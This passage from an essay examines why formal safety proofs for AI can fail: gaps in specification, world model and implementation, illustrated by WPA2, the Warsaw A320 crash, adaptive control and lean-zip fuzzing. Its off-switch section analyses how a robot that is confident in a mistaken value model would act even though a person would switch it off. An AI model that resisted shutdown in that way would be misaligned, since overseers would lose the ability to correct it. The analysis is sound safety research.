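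The first formal argument that the repaired protocol was safe came three years later. WPA2's specification runs to more than three thousand pages, and its mechanisms interact in ways that make it risky to study them one at a time. Cremers, Kiesl and Medinger (2020), in *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2*, built the first model detailed enough to detect the attack. It includes the handshake, the encryption and a sleep mode. Engineers had patched the protocol twice by then, and the analysis found no attacks on the session keys of the patched version. Cremers and Kiesl noted when they presented the proof that it took considerable human effort, because the researchers had to supply the software with many intermediate statements.

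The reader who thought the proof would be easy was probably too optimistic, at least about the whole protocol. But the work also shows that people can close a specification gap once they know where it is. The earlier proofs had been useful too. *Formal Methods and the KRACK Vulnerability*, a defence of formal methods by Galois, a company that sells them, points out that Mitchell and his co-author He had found a problem in an early version of WPA2, which led to improvements in the specification.

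The WPA2 case is weaker evidence about catastrophes. Green guessed that the IEEE's closed process had probably cost the industry tens of millions of dollars, which is a lot for one bug but far less serious than mass casualties. The case is useful mainly because experts overlooked a harm for 14 years even though everything involved was digital and documented. They could also overlook one in a system that acts on people or other living things.

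### The argument from unlisted harms

Critics of formal guarantees for AI think that such oversights are unavoidable where they matter most. Their argument runs as follows:

1. A proof covers only the properties in its specification, and whatever follows from them.
2. The catastrophes that people fear from AI run through human minds, living bodies and other machines.
3. Nobody can list all the harms that could come about in these ways.
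4. So any proof about an advanced AI system leaves out some catastrophic harms.

Misinformation illustrates the second and third premises. Andrew Dickson, a critic of both the Tegmark and Omohundro proposal and Guaranteed Safe AI, points out that a genuine photograph shown out of context can badly mislead people. A chatbot's developer cannot know whether a given answer will end up in a private email or a political speech. A specification that forbids false statements would still allow the photograph. To forbid misleading statements as well, it would have to describe what every possible audience already believes.

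Even in a world made only of software, it is hard to specify harmlessness. A programmer who favours proof-carrying code has drawn attention to the difference between two kinds of claim. One is that a program behaves as intended whatever happens to it:

for every input i, program S behaves correctly on i.

Engineers know how to prove claims of this form. They can show, for instance, that a program never runs two motors in opposite directions at once. The other kind of claim is that the program does no damage elsewhere:

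for every other system T, and every exchange between S and T, T comes to no harm.

An old database server somewhere on the internet may have an undiscovered bug that a particular series of ordinary requests would trigger. Proving that S never sends such a series would require a description of that server, including the bug, and of every other system S might reach. One could forbid S from affecting anything, but then S would be useless.

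Omohundro's plan avoids much of this problem by proving the infrastructure safe against AI. Engineers would take each important system T and prove that no message from anyone can harm it. That is a claim of the first form, about one system whose code the engineers have. This works for a power station's control software if they are willing to rebuild it. But they cannot rebuild an electorate or a human immune system, and the second premise was about things like these.

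The step from the argument's premises to its conclusion is also weak, because a specification can prevent a harm without mentioning it. A proof that a program never writes outside its own memory rules out whole families of attacks, including some that nobody has invented yet. A proof that a robot arm never leaves its cage protects everyone outside the cage from being struck, whatever they are doing. So even if nobody can list every harm, people may find a property that also excludes the unlisted ones.

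Such a property usually has to be very restrictive. The cage makes the arm safe by preventing nearly everything the arm could do, including nursing a patient. It is more accurate to conclude that a specification for a system that acts widely on people and nature must either leave out some catastrophic harms or forbid much useful activity. How much it must forbid depends on the task.

### The dispute over DNA synthesisers

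The most debated example is the DNA synthesiser, a machine that makes DNA to order. These machines have many uses in medicine and research, but a malicious person might use one to make something dangerous. Advocates of formal guarantees say people could build a synthesiser that provably does not make anything dangerous.

Dickson objects that nobody can define mathematically which sequences are harmful. A sequence can do harm in many ways, and whether it does depends on what happens inside a human body over months or years. He argues that a precise prediction would require a physical simulation of the whole body, which has about 36 trillion cells. In 2022 researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of a single cell, chosen for its simplicity, and this was at the limit of what anyone could do.

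Defenders of the proposals replied that he was attacking a stronger claim than anyone had made. The proposals speak of synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens, which is a much narrower matter than a general test for harm. Omohundro has explained how he thinks this would work. A biosafety board would examine sequences and keep a list of those it approved, each with a digital signature that nobody else could forge. The machine would check the signature before making anything. The theorem would then be:

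for every sequence x, if the machine makes x, then the board has signed x.

The word "harm" does not occur in it, and nobody has to simulate a body to prove it.

This answers Dickson's point about simulation, and it would be an improvement on machines that make whatever their owner asks for. But Tegmark and Omohundro do make the stronger claim. They write that anyone who wants an AI that "never lies, never escapes and never invents bioweapons" should impose those requirements and run only versions that provably obey them. An approved list guarantees only that the machine makes sequences the board has approved, which doesn't prove the last requirement. The public's safety still depends on the board's judgement. If the board approves a sequence that turns out to be dangerous, the machine will make it, even though the theorem still holds.

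The approved list makes V enormous because it forbids every sequence that nobody has reviewed, and most of those are harmless. A laboratory that wants to try a thousand new variants of a protein has to wait for a thousand approvals, or for a board willing to approve them in bulk. That restriction may be acceptable for a few especially dangerous technologies, but it would make little sense for an AI system whose value lies in doing things that nobody has thought of before.

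Nora Ammann, who works on ARIA's programme, has suggested a compromise between a list and a simulation. A verifier would use a sound overapproximation of danger, refusing anything that might be able to enter a human cell, rather than try to predict how ill a virus would make someone. She accepts that this rule would also refuse some useful gene therapies. The rule would still be a proxy, because it covers infection in people but not damage to crops or livestock.

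### Putting harm itself into the specification

If lists of harms are always incomplete, one alternative is to define harm in general and forbid whatever fits the definition. Philosophers have long argued about how to define harm, and since 2022 some computer scientists have tried to make the definition exact enough for a machine to use.

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual Harm*, compare what happened with what would have happened if the system had taken a default action, such as doing nothing. If U measures how well things go for a person, the harm is

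max(0, U(outcome under the default action) − U(actual outcome)),

averaged over whatever we do not know about the default outcome. Benefits do not cancel harms, because the formula never falls below zero.

Measuring harm against what would have happened otherwise is different from counting good and bad results. Suppose half of all patients with some disease survive without treatment. Drug A cures 60 per cent of patients and has no effect on the rest, half of whom survive anyway, so 80 per cent survive in total. Drug B also has an 80 per cent survival rate, but it cures all the survivors and kills the other 20 per cent through an allergic reaction. If the allergy is unrelated to the disease, half of the people drug B kills would have survived untreated, whereas drug A never kills anyone who would have lived. If survival counts as 1 and death as 0, the expected harm is 0 for drug A and 0.1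 for drug B. Many doctors would prefer drug A for this reason, but a specification that only limited the death rate would either accept both drugs or reject both.

The formula can miss harm when more than one party is ready to cause it. An automated supplier might ship a dangerous material to a buyer who uses it to kill people, when a rival would have shipped the same material if the first supplier had refused. Under the default action of not shipping, the same people die, so the two utilities are equal and the first supplier's harm is zero. A verifier that enforced a limit on this quantity would approve the shipment. If the rival runs the same software, its shipment would pass too. Both companies could then hold valid certificates that their systems do no harm, even though a shipment from either would lead to the deaths.

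*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) handles this case better because it bases its definition of harm on causation. In its theory, one event can cause another even if a backup would have produced the same result. To test for causation, we may hold certain facts fixed as they actually were, including that the rival shipped nothing. With that fact fixed, no one would have died if the first supplier had not shipped, so its shipment was a cause of the deaths. An action harms someone if it causes an outcome that is worse for them than an alternative outcome and below a default level of wellbeing.

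The default level is meant to distinguish harming people from failing to help them. If I keep a present I had meant to give a friend, she is worse off than she might have been, but few people would say I had harmed her, because she has not fallen below what she could reasonably expect.

People have to choose the default level, and in hard cases that choice determines whether a system counts as having caused harm. Suppose an AI system that monitors hospital data detects an epidemic early but does not report it, because nobody asked it to. Thousands of people die whom a warning would have saved. The system harmed them if the default level is being alive and well, but not if it is whatever would have happened without the system, since they would have died anyway. Both choices are consistent, and there is no mathematical reason to prefer either. A sensible regulator would probably choose the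 first for a public health system and the second for a chess program with access to the same data.

A general definition of harm therefore helps with harms that nobody listed, but it still covers only what the causal model contains and the utility function values. If the model contained only a heater, both would leave out the neighbour whose equipment lost power.

### Forbidden regions and open specifications

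Ammann thinks that much of the criticism asks too much of a specification. An engineer does not need to write down everything people value. She can mark out a region of dangerous states and prove that the system never enters it. Control engineers call this a reach-avoid problem. If x(t) is the state of the system at time t, A is the region to avoid and G is the goal, the controller has to ensure that

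x(t) is never in A, and x(t) is in G at some time t.

For a power grid, A might contain every state in which the frequency strays too far from its normal value or a line carries too much current. The operators don't need to predict how a blackout would affect hospitals, traffic lights or water pumps, because preventing a grid collapse also prevents the harms that would follow from it, including those nobody has listed. This works like the robot's cage, but it leaves the system enough freedom to do its job.

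The method works to the extent that harm can occur only through changes in a few variables that people can measure. Even on the grid, some harm occurs in other ways. For example, a controller can hold the frequency steady by cutting off a district when supplies run short, but region A, as described, has no variable for whether that district contains a hospital. Somebody has to notice this and add one.

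Ammann's other reply is that a formal specification is at least open to inspection. Regulators, engineers and the public can read it, dispute it and propose changes, with a record of each version. She contrasts this with the written principles that some companies use to train language models, where it is unclear how the text affects the model's behaviour. She also suggests using narrow AI tools to search for surprising consequences of a draft. A tool might find, for instance, that the grid's specification allows the controller to leave one district without power for a week.

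People can inspect a definition of safety and still miss what it omits, as happened with WPA2, although its documents were harder to obtain than they should have been. For some tasks, no safe region can be defined. One sceptic asked how anyone would specify that an AI must not exploit human psychology. Ammann herself does not consider the approach promising for chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended to define safety formally. She recommends it for power grids, supply chains and other systems that scientists understand well. This limit is sensible, but it excludes many of the systems that people now use most.

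### Checking a specification against its author's intent

Nobody can prove that a specification captures what people informally want, but there are ways to find mismatches. The simplest is to test the specification on examples.

Suppose someone wants a program that sorts a list of numbers, and specifies only that each number in the output must be at least as large as the one before. For the input 3, 1, 2, the specification accepts the correct output, 1, 2, 3, but it also accepts an empty list, which has no numbers in the wrong order. A program that deletes everything would therefore pass verification. One wrong answer is enough to reveal the mistake, which can be fixed by also requiring the output to contain exactly the numbers in the input.

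Researchers use this idea to grade specifications that AI systems write. *VERINA* (Ye, Yan and colleagues, 2025) set language models 189 programming tasks in the proof assistant Lean and checked whether each specification accepted correct behaviour and rejected incorrect behaviour. The best model tested, OpenAI's o4-mini, wrote a satisfactory specification on its first attempt in 51 per cent of cases. Current models probably do better, but the tasks were small and self-contained, and someone already knew the right answer to each.

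*CLEVER*, by Thakur, Lee and colleagues (2025), sets a stricter test. The model has to prove that its specification is equivalent to one written by a person, which it does not see while writing its own. The proof covers every input, not just a sample. However, the human specification may be wrong, and in practice people ask an AI to write a specification because they do not have one, which leaves nothing to compare the AI's version against.

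Known attacks can reveal gaps in the list of properties used to verify a security protocol. Singh and colleagues' method amounts to modeling a system known to be broken and checking whether the listed properties detect the fault. If they do not, the list is inadequate. This check is useful and takes little effort, and for WPA2 it directly exposed the missing property. It would have been harder to apply before 2017, when nobody had published the attack.

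Comparing two descriptions of the same system can reveal faults that no one has yet exploited. Arnaboldi and Riccobene (2026) did this for WPA3, the successor to WPA2. The standard describes WPA3's password protocol both as an exchange of messages between devices and as a set of states and transitions inside each device. Most earlier verification had focused on the messages. The researchers modelled both levels, obtained machine-checked proofs about them, identified several issues in the current standard, and proposed remedies. The flaw in WPA2 had also lain between the messages the devices sent each other and what each device did internally as a result.

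All these methods compare one formal object with another, or with examples that a person has judged, so whoever approves the specification has to understand it. Galois similarly concluded from WPA2 that the statement of a theorem must be readable as well as rigorous, because people who misunderstand what a proof covers may stop looking for problems in what it leaves out. A reader of the 2005 result would have had to notice that it was about keys and did not mention packet numbers.

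## When the model of the world is wrong

Even if the specification forbids exactly the right things, a safety proof covers only what its model allows. Let M be the set of all courses of events that the model allows, and R the set of those that can really happen. If M contains all of R, the model is a sound overapproximation. Otherwise, the courses of events in R but not in M form a world-model gap. For example, a front car may brake harder than the safe-distance proof assumes. The theorem does not apply in that case, and the outcome may be harmless or fatal.

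### The landing at Warsaw

On 14 September 1993, Lufthansa flight 2904 landed at Warsaw in heavy rain, ran off the end of the runway and caught fire. Of the 70 people on board, a pilot and a passenger died. The aircraft, an Airbus A320, was in working order. But its computers kept the spoilers and thrust reversers locked for nine seconds after the first wheels touched the ground, according to the *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw, 1994).

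Spoilers are panels that rise from the wings and destroy their lift, so that the aircraft's weight presses on its wheels. Thrust reversers redirect the engines' thrust forwards. Both are dangerous in flight, so the computers released them only when the aircraft passed a test for being on the ground:

- The spoilers could rise if the shock absorbers on both main landing gears were compressed, which took a load of at least 6,300 kg on each, or if the wheels on both were turning at more than 72 knots.
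- The reversers could deploy only if both shock absorbers were compressed.

The crew had heard warnings of sudden changes in the wind and, as their manual advised, came in about 20 knots faster than usual. By the time they landed, a passing storm front had given them a tailwind of 18 knots, above the limit of 10. They banked to the right to counter the crosswind, so the right wheels touched down first, 770 m along a 2,800 m runway. At that speed the wings still carried much of the weight. The left shock absorber did not compress until nine seconds after the right wheels touched down, at 1,525 m, and the spoilers and reversers did not start to work until it did. The wheel brakes, which worked only when the wheels were turning fast enough, started about four seconds later, and the tyres were probably sliding on a film of water from the start. The aircraft left the runway at 72 knots and hit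 an embankment 90 m further on. The investigators calculated that it would have needed about 310 m more runway to stop.

The braking logic worked as designed. The mistake was in an assumption about landings:

if the aircraft is on the runway, then both shock absorbers are compressed or both sets of wheels are turning fast.

The assumption that an aircraft on the runway passes the test holds for nearly all landings, but it failed at Warsaw, where the aircraft made a light, banked touchdown on a wet runway. A proof that the spoilers rise whenever a pilot selects them on the runway would have had to assume this, and it would have been valid even though the assumption was false. Preventing deployment in flight depends on the converse, that an aircraft which passes the test is on the ground, and nothing at Warsaw contradicted that. A test strict enough to prevent deployment in the air may be slow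 to detect an unusual landing.

The investigators named the crew's decisions as the cause of the accident. The cockpit displays showed the tailwind, and the pilots could still have broken off the landing. The investigators treated the braking logic as a contributing factor. The pilots had no way to override it, so the investigators recommended that the manufacturer look into an emergency override. An override would have made braking depend instead on the judgement of the pilots, who wrongly believed that both sets of wheels were down.

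### A stability proof and the lag it left out

In control engineering, differences between the model and the real world have undermined published theorems. By the end of the 1970s, researchers had proved that several kinds of adaptive controller were stable. An adaptive controller adjusts its own settings while it runs, which is useful when engineers do not know the exact properties of the machine or process it controls. Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1985) showed in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* that the proofs depended on an assumption that real systems do not satisfy.

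Their example starts from a very simple model. The output y responds to the control signal u according to

y′ = −y + 2u,

where y′ is the rate of change of y. The engineer wants the output to follow a command r in the way that a reference model would:

m′ = −3m + 3r.

The controller sets u = k₁r − k₂y. With k₁ = 1.5 and k₂ = 1, the plant would behave exactly like the reference model, but the controller starts without these numbers. It uses the error e = y − m to adjust both gains continually:

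k₁′ = −γer and k₂′ = γey,

where γ is a positive number that sets the speed of learning. To prove stability, define

V = e²/2 + [(k₁ − 1.5)² + (k₂ − 1)²]/γ.

V measures how far the error and the gains are from their ideal values. Differentiating V and substituting the equations above cancels every term but one, leaving V′ = −3e². So V never increases, the error and the gains stay bounded, and for any bounded command the error converges to zero. The argument also holds for other values of the plant's constants, as long as the engineer knows which direction the control signal pushes the output.

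In the actual plant, the control signal passed through an additional stage before it took full effect. In control engineers' notation, where s stands for differentiation, the model was 2/(s + 1) and the plant was

2/(s + 1) × 229/(s² + 30s + 229).

The second factor is the omitted term. It equals 1 for a constant signal and delays a slowly changing one by about 0.13 seconds, which is short compared with the plant's response time of about one second. Designers often leave out such terms to keep the controller simple.

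To see what the omitted term does, hold the gains fixed. In the model, the output obeys y′ = −(1 + 2k₂)y + 2k₁r, which is stable for every k₂ above −0.5, and a larger gain only makes the response faster. With the omitted term, stability depends on the polynomial

s³ + 31s² + 259s + 229 + 458k₂,

and a standard test shows that for positive gains the system is stable only if 229 + 458k₂ is less than 31 × 259, which means that k₂ must stay below about 17. Above that, the output oscillates at about 16 radians per second in ever larger swings, because at that frequency the lag makes each correction push the output the wrong way.

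An adaptive controller can take k₂ past this limit by itself. Suppose the command is constant and a small hum contaminates the measured output. The hum appears in both e and y, so their product contains the square of the hum. This square is never negative, so it pushes k₂ upwards for as long as the hum lasts. Rohrs and colleagues proved that the adjustment mechanism has infinite gain, meaning that its output can be arbitrarily large relative to its input. A disturbance at any frequency, or even a constant offset, could therefore raise the controller's gain until the omitted dynamics made the system unstable. Commands at particular frequencies could do the same, as 0.3 + 1.85 sin 16.1t did in one simulation.

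The proofs required designers to know the plant's exact relative degree, which is roughly the number of stages of lag between the control signal and the output. That assumption failed because the relative degree is one in the model but three in the plant. Rohrs and colleagues pointed out that every physical system has fast dynamics that nobody can usefully model, and that no designer can isolate a plant from small disturbances such as the 60 Hz hum of mains electricity. They concluded that the published algorithms would probably become unstable if engineers built them as written.

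Control theorists argued about this for years. In *Failures of Adaptive Control Theory and their Resolution*, Anderson (2005) describes the counterexample as an attempt to disqualify all adaptive control algorithms, and includes it among several failures that had to be explained and remedied before people could trust the technology. One proposed remedy was to use commands varied enough for the controller to identify the plant accurately, because the system then tolerates some modelling error. Rohrs and colleagues replied that it might tolerate very little. The commands that caused instability in their paper were already varied enough by the usual measure, so the variation also had to be at low frequencies.

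Other remedies changed the adjustment rule. *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (2021) describes corrections that stop the gains from building up, and proofs that a system stays bounded if its gains adapt only within a bounded set. In the example, capping k₂ at 10 would keep it well below 17. But changing gains can make a system unstable even if each value would be safe when held fixed, so a cap needs its own proof.

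*Adaptive Control of Scalar Plants in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (Hussain, Matsutani and colleagues, 2013) proves that, for simple plants of this kind, the system stays bounded for any command and for a class of omitted dynamics that includes the counterexample. According to the paper, most of the solutions from the 1980s and 1990s were qualitative or held only locally. By 2013, industry was already using adaptive control widely, according to a timeline from the IEEE Control Systems Society (2021).

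The newer theorem still assumes that the omitted dynamics belong to the class it covers. This assumption is much weaker than assuming that no dynamics were omitted, and engineers can support it by measuring how the machine responds at different frequencies.

### Learning from dangerous experiments

Sometimes a system builds its world model from data that it collects as it runs. Suppose an engineer is tuning a drone's flight controller. Each trial is a real flight, and she wants to find the best setting without ever trying one that crashes the drone. Safe Bayesian optimisation is a family of algorithms for this problem. For each untried setting x, the algorithm uses the results so far to compute an estimate μ(x) of the safety margin and an uncertainty σ(x). It tries x only if the margin would be adequate even in a bad case:

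μ(x) − βσ(x) ≥ 0.

If β is correct, a theorem guarantees that, with high probability, no trial is ever unsafe. The correct β depends on B, an upper bound on the "norm" of the true safety function. The norm is larger when the function rises and falls more sharply. The engineer has to supply B, and no amount of testing can confirm it. After any finite number of flights, some functions agree with every result but drop below zero between two tested settings, and only the assumed bound rules them out.

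Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, identified this bound as a central obstacle to using the guarantee in practice. They also found that implementations typically set β by rule of thumb instead of calculating it, so the theorem no longer applied. When they ran an implementation like this on artificial functions, some runs tried unsafe settings. They corrected the calculation of β, but the algorithm still needed the bound B.

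So they designed another algorithm that assumes only that measurement errors never exceed E and that the safety margin never changes by more than L per unit of x. If a flight at setting x gives a measured margin of y, every setting within (y − E)/L of x is safe. With y = 8, E = 1 and L = 5, the algorithm can move up to 1.4 units. In their experiments, it stayed safe and outperformed the existing method on several kinds of function.

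Trials cannot confirm L either. If the margin can really change by 10 per unit, a setting 1.4 units away could have a margin of −7. But L has a physical meaning. An engineer may know how sharply a motor or a wing can respond, whereas few people have an intuition for a norm in an abstract space of functions. *Safe Exploration in Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* (Tokmak and colleagues, 2025) instead estimates B from the data, with a statistical guarantee on the estimate. The method was tested on a real inverted pendulum, a pole that falls over unless a motor keeps it balanced. Estimating B from data still requires some assumption about how the function behaves where nobody has measured it.

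### A robot that waits for permission

An AI system that makes plans has a world model of its own, and a guarantee about its conduct may hold only if that model is right. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *The Off-Switch Game*, asked when a robot would let a person switch it off. The robot is considering an action that is worth U to the person. It does not know U, but it has a probability distribution over the possible values. It can do one of three things:

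- Act at once, which is worth E[U], the average of U over the robot's beliefs.
- Switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- Propose the action and wait. If the person knows U and decides rationally, she allows the action when U is positive and otherwise switches the robot off, so waiting is worth E[max(U, 0)].

Because max(U, 0) is never less than U or 0, waiting is worth at least as much as acting or switching off. Suppose the robot believes that U is 10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting is then worth 2 and waiting is worth 6, because the person prevents the bad case. A robot whose only aim is to benefit the person therefore has a reason to leave the off switch alone, and nobody has to program obedience separately.

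Carey (2018) showed in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* that a robot's reason to wait for a person's decision can disappear if programmers make a mistake in its model of what people value. (In CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a robot learns what a person wants.) Suppose the mistake makes the robot certain that an action's value, U, is 10 when it is really −10, and that people make the wrong decision one time in ten. The robot expects the person to stop a good action one time in ten, so it values waiting at 9 and acting at 10. It therefore acts, although the person would have stopped it nine times out of ten. Pressing the off switch would not change the robot's beliefs, because it is certain that the action is good and would treat the press as a human error.

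A robot need not be completely certain for this to happen. Let p be the probability it gives to U = 10 rather than −10, and let ε be the person's error rate. Then

waiting is worth 10(p − ε), and acting is worth 10(2p − 1).

Waiting is worth more only if p is less than 1 − ε. With an error rate of one in ten, a robot that is 85 per cent sure waits and one that is 95 per cent sure acts. This is sensible if the robot's confidence is justified, but the theorem gives no reason to think it is.

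Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had already shown that the incentive to wait depends on how uncertain the robot is and how rational the person is. Carey argued that a programming error can remove the uncertainty, and that people rely on the off switch to protect them from just such errors. He called for systems that obey shutdown commands under weaker assumptions, such as that one small, verified module is correct.

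### Can anyone model the world well enough?

AI systems that act widely in the world would need models of things much harder to describe than a short lag. Dickson argues that physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of rules from which a proof could start. Even with complete rules, engineers would need detailed data about the state of the world when the system begins to act, and he thinks they will not get it for most AI threats. In 2024, researchers at Google finished mapping about one millionth of a human brain, which took years of work and 1.4 petabytes of data.

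Dickson also points to the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. Engineers had formally checked the software for internal faults, but they had not formally checked the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed. By one analysis, software accounts for about a fifth of the risk, so eliminating software faults would leave about four fifths of it. He does not expect AI at the level of a human expert to make much difference, because human experts have already spent millions of hours on the modelling.

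Hatfield-Dodds (2024), in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, accepts that verification has a place among other methods, but he says of the plan by Dalrymple and colleagues that "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit". Someone still has to convince him that the world model matches the world. He would rather researchers asked directly what could go wrong and why it would or would not happen. (He also thinks that explicit software cannot compete with machine learning at what machine learning does best.)

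Moving the problem can still be useful, because one model of a power grid can be used to check thousands of plans. Ammann adds that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a formal model, like a formal specification, at least lets people inspect them. Rohrs and colleagues could attack the stability proofs because the assumption about relative degree was stated explicitly. The people who wrote the proofs had also been able to read it, and they relied on it anyway.

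Ammann's main reply to Dickson is that a model must be accurate but need not be exact. As with the heater, bounds are enough, so engineers do not need a complete description of the system's starting state. Her example of a useful simplification is Google DeepMind's table-tennis robot, which trained in a simulation. The engineers could not easily model the soft rubber hitting the ball, so they represented it with three extra springs. The robot beat all the beginners it played and lost to all the advanced players. She acknowledges that nobody had certified the error in this model. A table-tennis robot can also be wrong occasionally without serious harm.

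Bounds also become useless if uncertainty grows quickly. Suppose a forecaster knows today's temperature to within 0.1 degrees, and the uncertainty doubles every day. After ten days the bound is about 100 degrees either way, which is still sound but rules out almost nothing. Ammann accepts this limit and considers the approach best suited to systems not dominated by chaotic dynamics.

For errors that remain in the model, she proposes monitoring the system as it runs and switching to a more cautious backup controller if the observations depart from what the model allows. If a towel over the heater makes the temperature climb from 20 to 26 degrees in the first minute, twice the rise the model allows, a monitor can cut the power long before the heater reaches 50. But if the towel falls on the heater at 44 degrees and the temperature rises by 10 degrees in a minute, the heater passes the limit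 before the next reading. Monitoring works when it detects the mismatch early enough for the backup controller to prevent the harm.

In a later comment, Hatfield-Dodds called monitoring an excellent idea, but said it would be pointless if its advocates believed they had a guarantee. This is a fair objection to anyone who presents the guarantee as unconditional. But the proofs discussed here hold only under certain conditions, and monitoring checks whether some of those conditions are met.

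Ammann also suggests verifying a system over short periods. Operators could approve an AI controller for a limited time, then shut it down or switch to a safe mode unless it passes verification again. In one design, a capable controller stays in charge only while a backup could still return the system to safety, so engineers need to predict the capable controller's behaviour only a couple of steps ahead. But someone still has to prove that the backup can recover the system, and that proof has to cover the whole recovery. Short periods also help less with delayed harms. A new virus may spread for weeks before anyone falls ill, and every check during that time could find nothing wrong.

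### Models of people

People are the hardest part of the environment to model, and many of the AI harms that critics fear depend on what people do. If the model allows each person a set of possible behaviours, as Dalrymple and colleagues recommend, it is hard to make that set large enough to cover what people actually do but small enough that any useful system can be proved safe.

A safety proof can account for human behavior without predicting it when people can affect the system only in a few ways. Consider a hospital pump that delivers a drug at a rate a nurse types in. The model can allow the nurse to press any keys in any order, and engineers can still prove that the pump never exceeds a fixed rate, whatever the nurse intends. But the model does not include which drug is in the pump, so the nurse could still load the wrong one.

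A system that writes messages is very different. If the model allows readers to do anything physically possible, any message might be followed by violence, so the verifier has to reject every message. For the verifier to approve even a recipe, the engineer must exclude some reactions from the model, and soundness then depends on a claim about human psychology. One commenter asked Ammann to sketch a sound overapproximation of human psychology, but nobody has produced one that would let a chatbot pass.

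Sanjit Seshia and his colleagues, who study formal methods for AI systems, describe the same difficulty in driving. If the model lets other drivers do anything, an accident is always possible, and the verifier reports too many false alarms to be useful. They recommend using probabilities where people can estimate them reliably and sets of possibilities elsewhere. They warn that hand-made models of people miss much of the variety in human behaviour, and that models learned from data are sensitive to the quality of that data. In systems that rely on sensors, engineers may not know all the variables that matter.

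Seshia and colleagues also suggest working backwards from the specification. An algorithm would look for the weakest assumptions about the environment that are enough for a proof, and the system would monitor those assumptions as it ran. This would give engineers a definite list of things to check. They report that the approach is feasible in simple cases but needs more work before it is practical.

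A model of a crowd can be much more useful if it assigns probabilities to outcomes instead of only listing what is possible. A million homes that each draw either 10 kilowatts or nothing could together demand anything up to 10,000 megawatts, and a grid built for that would be enormously expensive. If each home draws power a fifth of the time, independently of the others, total demand averages 2,000 megawatts and almost always stays within 20 megawatts of that. But this narrow range depends on the homes acting independently. On a cold evening, two fifths of them might draw power at once, raising demand to 4,000 megawatts. An AI system that sent every household the same message could have a similar effect.

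Ammann limits her claims accordingly. She thinks the approach is less suited to chatbots and to problems that depend on the actions of individuals, unless something like the law of large numbers evens those actions out. She also excludes AI systems that could discover and exploit new physical principles, because they could do things that no existing world model allows.

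## When the proof does not cover the machine that runs

Even with the right specification and a sound model of the world, a machine can do what its proof rules out if it differs from the machine in the proof. This difference is the implementation gap. The heater proof assumes that the thermostat's "off" command cuts the current. If the relay is welded shut, the command no longer cuts the current, so the proof no longer applies.

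Sergey, in *What We Talk about When We Talk about Formally Verified Systems*, separates the trusted base from the rest using the example of a compiler, a program that translates what programmers write into instructions for a processor. The theorem that a compiler for the language C is correct has this form:

for every valid C program P and every input i, C(P, i) = X(compile(P), i).

C(P, i) is the result P should give according to a mathematical definition of the C language. X(Q, i) is the result of running the instructions Q according to a mathematical definition of the processor. A proof of the theorem removes the need to trust the function "compile", however complicated it is, but people still have to trust both definitions and the program that checked the proof. If X misdescribes the processor, compiled programs can give wrong answers even though the theorem is true.

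Most verified programs depend on a longer chain. Suppose an engineer writes the thermostat's rule in the proof assistant Lean and proves that it never turns the element on above 45 degrees. The real heater obeys the theorem only if all of the following hold:

1. Lean's kernel, the small program that checks proofs, accepts only valid ones.
2. The heater runs the function that the theorem is about, and the unproven code around it passes on the correct readings.
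3. Lean's compiler turns the function into equivalent C code, and a C compiler turns that into equivalent instructions.
4. Lean's runtime, the library that manages memory and reads files for every Lean program, behaves as the proof assumes.
5. The operating system and the processor carry out the instructions correctly.
6. The sensor, the wiring and the relay work.

Engineers can prove some of these things too, but the proofs always depend in the end on physical parts that someone has to test. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) points out that an incorrect C compiler can undermine the source-code verification of seL4, the best-known verified operating-system kernel.

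A model of the processor may also give the right results but leave out how long they take. Suppose a verified program checks a password letter by letter and stops at the first wrong letter. It accepts the right password and rejects all others, as its specification requires. But it takes slightly longer to reject a guess whose first letter is right, so an attacker who can time the answers can work out the password one letter at a time. For eight lower-case letters this takes at most 208 guesses, while trying every combination could take about 209 billion. No proof about a model that omits timing can rule out this attack. The problem is serious for an operating-system kernel, which must keep the programs on a computer from learning each other's secrets.

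### A compression program that AI agents proved correct

Many programs compress data with a library called zlib. Ten AI agents, working autonomously, wrote a version of it in Lean, named lean-zip, and proved it correct. One of their main theorems is:

for every string of bytes D shorter than 1,073,741,824 bytes, and every compression level k, decompress(compress(D, k)) = D.

The theorem guarantees that any file smaller than one gigabyte is unchanged after lean-zip compresses and decompresses it. It does not cover larger files or files that lean-zip did not compress, such as one that an attacker has built to make the decompressor fail. Taken alone, the theorem would also hold for a program that returned every file without compressing it, but the agents proved other results about the compression format that exclude such a program.

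*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a programmer's attempt to break lean-zip in April 2026. The programmer removed the theorems, specifications and documentation, then gave the remaining code to Anthropic's AI model Claude. The programmer did not tell Claude that the code had been verified, fearing that it might then stop early.

Claude ran 16 fuzzers on six parts of the library, including the compressor, the decompressors and the code that unpacks archives. Fuzzers are programs that run software on many altered inputs and record the ones that make it fail. Claude also wrote 48 attack files by hand, based on known weaknesses of zlib, and used tools that report misuse of memory. In about 19 hours the fuzzers ran the code 105,823,818 times. They found no memory fault in the Lean code, but they exposed two bugs in places the proofs did not cover.

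One bug was in the code that reads ZIP archives. An archive contains a header that gives the compressed size of each file in it. Lean-zip requested that much memory without comparing the number with the size of the archive. A 156-byte archive can give a size of several billion gigabytes, and lean-zip crashed when it tried to reserve the space. The ordinary unzip program checks the number first. The proofs missed this bug because the agents had proved nothing about the archive reader.

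The other bug was in Lean's runtime. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves 24 + n bytes of memory, because it needs 24 for its own records. It computes this sum with 64 binary digits, so any total above 2⁶⁴ − 1 starts again from zero. If the header gives the largest possible size, n = 2⁶⁴ − 1, then

24 + (2⁶⁴ − 1) = 2⁶⁴ + 23, which the computer stores as 23.

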